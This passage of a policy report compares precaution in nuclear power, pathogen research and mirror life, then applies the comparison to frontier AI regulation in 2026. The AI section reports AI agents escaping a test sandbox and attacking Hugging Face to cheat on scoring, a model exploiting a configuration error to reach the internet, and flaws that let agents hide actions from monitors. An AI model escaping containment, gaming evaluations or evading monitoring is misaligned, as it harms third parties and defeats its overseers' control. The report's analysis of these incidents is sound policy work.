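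Part of the gap arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the average record of many American laboratories, and Fouchier's may well be safer than average. Most of it comes from multiplying small probabilities. If five safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, all five fail together 1 time in 10^15. But a single mistake can defeat them all, as flooding did with the generators. For example, a worker might believe a sample is harmless and handle it in an ordinary room. If the chance of such a mistake is 1 in 10,000, it accounts for nearly all the risk.

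A regulator can reject 33 billion years as her working estimate without deciding who is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 99.9 percent chance that Fouchier is right and a 0.1 percent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is. The yearly risk is then at least 1 in 10 million, over 3,000 times his estimate. A risk that low might still be acceptable. But if their lowest figure were correct, the 2,000 expected deaths a year, valued at $7 million each, would cost $14 billion, far more than any flu laboratory could plausibly be worth.

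### A pause, a narrow rule and another pause

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories reported several blunders, including a shipment of ordinary bird flu contaminated with H5N1. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about twenty projects, roughly half of which the National Institutes of Health later exempted.

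During the pause, the NIH commissioned a risk assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 2016 report mostly compared enhanced pathogens with natural ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to calculate absolute risks. So the pause gave officials time to study the dispute over probabilities but didn't settle it.

The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new review system replaced it. Under that system, a government panel weighed a project's risks and benefits before the funding decision. Only a handful of projects reached the panel, and in 2023 the government's advisory board recommended reviewing more kinds of research. A broader policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect a year later.

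On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and ended such funding in countries of concern such as China. Researchers who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The order also called for a plan to cover research done without federal money, which earlier rules had largely missed.

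The NIH then asked scientists to identify their own affected work, and in July 2025 it suspended dozens of projects. Some involved tuberculosis, which already infects much of humanity and is unlikely to cause a new pandemic. The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement policy, but they missed the September deadline. Suspensions of uncertain length are hard on laboratories because staff leave and experiments can't always resume where they stopped.

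Both pauses show how much depends on how the restricted research is defined. The 2017 rule was so narrow that it covered very little research, and the 2025 order was broad enough to cover work that few people consider a pandemic threat. Regulators of pathogen research have to predict what an experiment will produce, whereas the regulator in the economists' models can observe a technology's level of development.

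### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium might escape many human, animal and plant immune defences, and that the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not eat it. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence shows it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

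Some researchers who had been working towards mirror cells gave up the goal, which they thought was at least a decade away. This is the clearest case in this section of people trying to stop a technology before it exists, when there are no companies to compensate and no customers who would miss it.

Scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. Few scientists supported building a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about how close to one research should be allowed to get. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules as possible medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some chemists object to restrictions on tools that would help make these molecules but would also bring researchers closer to creating a living mirror cell.

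The agreement so far is encouraging but easy to overvalue. Most people have given up very little by agreeing, because nearly all the expected medical benefits come from molecules that aren't alive. No government or company that is close to success and wants to continue has tested the agreement yet. The danger also remains a prediction, and critics can't disprove it without coming close to what the scientists want to avoid.

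### The three cases compared

| | Reactors | Enhanced pathogens | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Reactors can close, but contamination lasts for decades | Little or none once a virus spreads widely | Probably none once they spread |
| How people learn of danger | Decades of operation and many small failures | Staff infections, or possibly the outbreak itself | Theory and work on non-living molecules |
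| Who bears it | Neighbours and taxpayers, sometimes in other countries | Potentially everyone | Potentially everyone, and other species |
| What stopping loses | Electricity, and lives if coal replaces it | Possible help with vaccines and surveillance | Little so far |

The case for a complete halt is weakest for reactors. Their accidents are terrible but limited in scale, operators learn from small failures, and the German and Japanese studies found that the alternatives also killed people. The case for safer designs is much stronger, because the worst few accidents cause nearly all the damage.

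Caution is harder to evaluate for enhanced pathogens, because the benefits of the research are nearly as uncertain as its risks. Nobody has measured the losses from the 2014 pause as Jarvis and colleagues did for the German nuclear phase-out. Most virology can continue without the few experiments that cause the greatest concern, so restricting only those would sacrifice less than a broad limit and may remove most of the danger. Of these cases, mirror bacteria could do the least reversible harm and would be the smallest loss to give up, so stopping work on them early is unusually attractive.

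### Disasters that did not happen

The fact that no laboratory started a flu pandemic during the pause of 2014 to 2017 is almost no evidence that the pause worked. If ten laboratories would each have had a 0.1 percent chance per year of starting one without the pause, the chance that none would do so in three years was still 97 percent.

It would be equally wrong to infer that the research was safe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's data covered 2,044 laboratory-years without a pandemic. The chance of that would be 13 percent under their highest estimate of the risk and 82 percent under their lowest. The record is even weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest, because few of those laboratories worked on viruses that could cause a pandemic. To rule out a risk of 0.01 percent a year per laboratory with reasonable confidence, a regulator would need about 30,000 laboratory-years of the relevant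 work without a pandemic.

Germany's phase-out has the same problem. On the figures above, its 17 reactors had about a 0.03 percent chance of a disaster like Fukushima each year, or 0.3 percent over a decade. The absence of a disaster therefore can't show whether closing them prevented one. Individual deaths from air pollution can't be identified either, but researchers can estimate their number because many people breathe polluted air every day. This makes the harm from caution easier to measure than the benefit, even when the benefit is larger. No surviving society could have had a disaster that killed everyone, so the absence of one from the historical record is uninformative too.

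French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, according to Wheatley and colleagues, and the regulator could learn a great deal from the near misses among them. Laboratories could report infections and failed safeguards in the same way. But this works only if large disasters develop from common small failures. If the most extreme disasters, known as dragon kings, have causes of their own, a regulator could study thousands of minor events and still fail to anticipate one.

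## Applying the arguments to frontier AI

Nuclear power and virus research have accident records, but frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time) has caused no catastrophes that could be used to estimate how likely one is. The available evidence comes from expert surveys, a year of smaller incidents, and the first attempts by companies and governments to slow development.

### What experts think the probability is

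Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed scientists who publish at leading AI conferences. Among other things, it asks them how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10 percent and the mean about 18 percent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on that round, adds that 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

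Each respondent receives a randomly chosen version of the question, and one version is limited to the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that every version had a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. This stability is reassuring because wording strongly affects answers elsewhere in the survey. In the 2024 round, for example, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but put the date for automating every occupation at 2098.

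Only about 10 percent of the scientists invited in 2024 responded, and the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less. A self-selected group can give very different answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50 percent.

Some current and former company researchers also give high figures. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half in a series of interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The organisers of the interviews found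 participants through their own contacts and admit that the group isn't representative.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel more specifically to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The next table gives the median expert's answers, from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

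| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts survey, because they include disasters from which humanity would recover and leave out a permanent loss of control that killed few people.

Even so, the panel's figures are useful for checking proposed rules. At the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1 percent a month, a single company would run an 11 percent risk in a year. That is more than the median expert expects from all AI by 2100, even if AI progresses rapidly. Someone who accepts the panel's figures should want a much lower limit.

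### Can anyone estimate this?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Human extinction has no comparable past cases, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its probability. A forecaster's record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 100 unrelated events, another gives 0.1 percent, and the second is right. There is a 90 percent chance that none of the events happens, which would make it hard to tell which forecaster was better.

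Tokson wants policymakers to act without waiting for better estimates. The two scientists hold that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, but Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much existing law.

His reply makes a convincing case for doing something, but it doesn't help a regulator decide how strict to be. In the earlier example of a hard cap, lowering the initial chance of harm from 20 percent to 0.2 percent raised the best cap from 2 to about 250. The surveys support Koh and Sanguanmoo's premise that experts disagree widely, but they don't measure the probability of harm. Nobody has measured a tail exponent for AI either, because there are no large losses to estimate one from.

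Others doubt that the scenarios are plausible. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls them science fiction that helps AI companies recruit. It also cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which concluded that safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons. RAND added that this could change if militaries bring AI into their launch decisions.

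### Released weights and hosted models

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can change or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy. In July 2025, Sam Altman delayed an OpenAI model whose weights the company planned to publish, to allow more safety tests, and pointed out that nobody can recall weights after their release, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*.

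Adoption of a hosted model is technically reversible, though schools or hospitals may come to depend on it, as Acemoglu and Lensman fear. In June 2026, an American order suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two hosted models that Anthropic had already released. A similar order would not have affected copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Hosting stops being reversible if someone steals the weights, so a hosted model needs strong protection against theft. The same model may need a lower cap if its developer intends to publish it, because publication cannot be reversed. A lower cap in one country would achieve less if companies elsewhere published equally capable models. Chinese laboratories released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan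 article hostile to AI regulation.

### Were the 2026 incidents early bad news?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. They escaped their isolated environment, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. The agents accessed limited data and several accounts, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Anthropic disclosed that month that its own models had accessed real organisations' systems during tests.

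OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack did little damage and hurt nobody.

How much such incidents should worry a regulator depends on how much more likely they are if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous. If the incidents are three times as likely with dangerous AI, her estimate should rise to 25 percent. If careless testing would probably have produced them even with safe AI, so they are only 1.2 times as likely with dangerous AI, it should rise to just under 12 percent.

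In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), treats the Hugging Face attack as a serious warning. He argues that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and that such agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. The alternative view, that OpenAI's containment failed and the company repaired it, explains how the agents got out but not why hundreds of them attacked a target that nobody had given them. That behavior is better evidence about the technology than the escape is. The ratio is probably well above 1, though nobody knows how to measure it.

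The incidents also count against some of the models' assumptions. People learned about this danger by running many advanced agents at once, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn just by waiting. Keeping AI out of banks or schools would not have prevented the incidents, because the agents were still in the developers' own tests. The harm came from the tests themselves, although Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a small test does almost no harm to outsiders.

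### Pauses and early stopping

In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It paused again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. METR and Redwood Research later reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

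Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). The company wants to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can welcome any early stop without knowing the reasons for it. OpenAI's training pauses were different because the company received bad news, made repairs and then became confident enough to resume. An outsider can't tell whether that confidence was justified or only weak optimism. Motives are also unclear. Anthropic says no incident caused its delay, while one critic on social media called it a missed deadline presented as restraint.

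The pauses were also short. On Gan's assumptions, six weeks devoted entirely to safety research would lower the hazard by about 28 percent.

OpenAI's own statements give some support to the models of racing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause hurt the company competitively, and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. We would expect this if competition discourages caution, but it doesn't show how far the companies' choices are from what society would want.

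### Caps that companies set for themselves

Several AI companies have safety frameworks with capability thresholds. When a model crosses one, the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards before going further. Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 that the industry adopt common thresholds, with limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested an agreed maximum for the yearly growth of frontier capability.

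OpenAI's new proposal resembles an adaptive cap, but in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model a regulator sets the cap on society's behalf. A company that sets its own cap has a strong incentive to set it where it would have stopped anyway. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI leaves open how to enforce the limits.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The company calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. So the theory's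 assumption that a regulator can observe the level of development doesn't yet hold for perplexity.

Company promises are also easy to withdraw. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result on time consistency doesn't apply here, because it concerns a regulator with no rivals. A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, so the models of racing would lead us to expect the withdrawal.

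Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Even a sincere promise doesn't solve the problem of weak optimism, because when the developer stops still depends on what it believes.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks for a law that includes a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If every generation needed the help of the one before, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. Anthropic's version therefore restricts very little.

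A waiting period also limits how often a company takes a step, but not how large each step is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit restricts both by setting the highest level allowed on each date. Another principle in Amodei's proposed law would come closer to this by letting the authorities block training or deployment when a model's safeguards don't match its capabilities.

### What the laws do

The EU AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision for a limited time. Unlike the sandboxes in the economic models, these do not restrict which sectors may adopt AI or what level a developer may reach. Under the Act, a large developer of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which could be less than the profit from a successful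 new model.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power under Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model. This power is closer to a cap, but it applies only to a model's availability on the European market, so a company could still use the model privately to develop its successor. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

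California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Disclosure could help a regulator who knows less than the companies, though it doesn't limit development. Thezvi worries that companies can satisfy such rules on paper, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for California's law alongside its own policy.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. A voluntary rule would change nothing in most of the models, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it can work if each firm is willing to slow down as long as its rival does. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his own proposal for independent evaluators with employee-like access, who could expose cheating sooner. According to thezvi, companies have not yet given evaluators all the access they promised.

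None of these measures taxes development according to its risk. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and impose a fixed cap by permanently banning superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform society, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They recommend that governments build *resilience*, the ability to withstand failures and recover from them, through measures such as better cyber defences. They argue that restrictions on who may have powerful models are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so a single failure could do more damage.

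The events of 2026 give them some support. Hugging Face survived the attack. When OpenAI used agents to test its defences, it found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers have since released updated versions. The ability to find such flaws therefore helps defenders as well as attackers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considers smaller disasters much more likely than global ones. Its median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some panelists thought such events would serve as warnings and lead to protective laws before anything worse happened.

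If failures grow gradually, resilience may be enough, and a strict cap would sacrifice benefits for little extra safety. But resilience only works if society survives the first very large failure. Repairing software wouldn't help much against a system that found new flaws faster than people could fix them. As with reactors, a record of small incidents can't rule out a disaster with a different cause, and nobody has shown whether AI failures will grow gradually.

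Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, suggest preparing to regulate without restricting much yet. They favour spending heavily on expertise, testing and legal powers, because an agency takes years to build and hasty early rules are hard to undo. Their example is a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Their argument applies option value to the regulator's own choices. They wrote in April, before the Hugging Face attack, and accept that serious dangers could make stronger regulation necessary. They therefore disagree with Amodei partly about whether it is necessary yet.

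### What delay would give up

Some benefits of AI are already measurable. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of about 5,000 customer-support workers by roughly 15 percent. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening detected 29 percent more cancers than standard screening and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

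Slow adoption would have delayed gains like these, but a halt to frontier development would not have taken them away, because they came from systems that already existed. A halt would delay the benefits of later models, which nobody can measure yet. Winter and Bullock think those benefits could include preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case slowing AI would carry its own tail risk.

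### Who would hold the power

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He also argues that the largest companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance.

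The economic models can't be used to assess this objection, because the planner in them never abuses her power. One reply is that a threshold near the frontier restricts the leading companies and leaves smaller ones alone, though it could protect the leaders from competitors about to catch up. Another is that fast progress may also concentrate power. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gives roughly a 25 percent chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

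### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn very little from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. He thinks they can learn far more from today's models. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also rejects the idea that AI is a gamble with fixed odds, because he thinks developers can change them. Cowen made a similar objection to Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

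Amodei opposes a complete pause because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can make it safe. The strength of the first reason depends on how close and how careless the rival is, as the earlier examples of a one-sided pause showed. Whether developers can make advanced AI safe is the point in dispute. Amodei's claim that extra time would greatly reduce the risk is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces it.

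Others think pacing isn't enough. Irving says the companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, since each could stop on its own. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

Amodei's main reason for urgency is that AI increasingly helps build its successors. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup came from AI doing research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR considered most informative. This supports Koh and Sanguanmoo's premise that developers know things about the technology that outsiders can't check.
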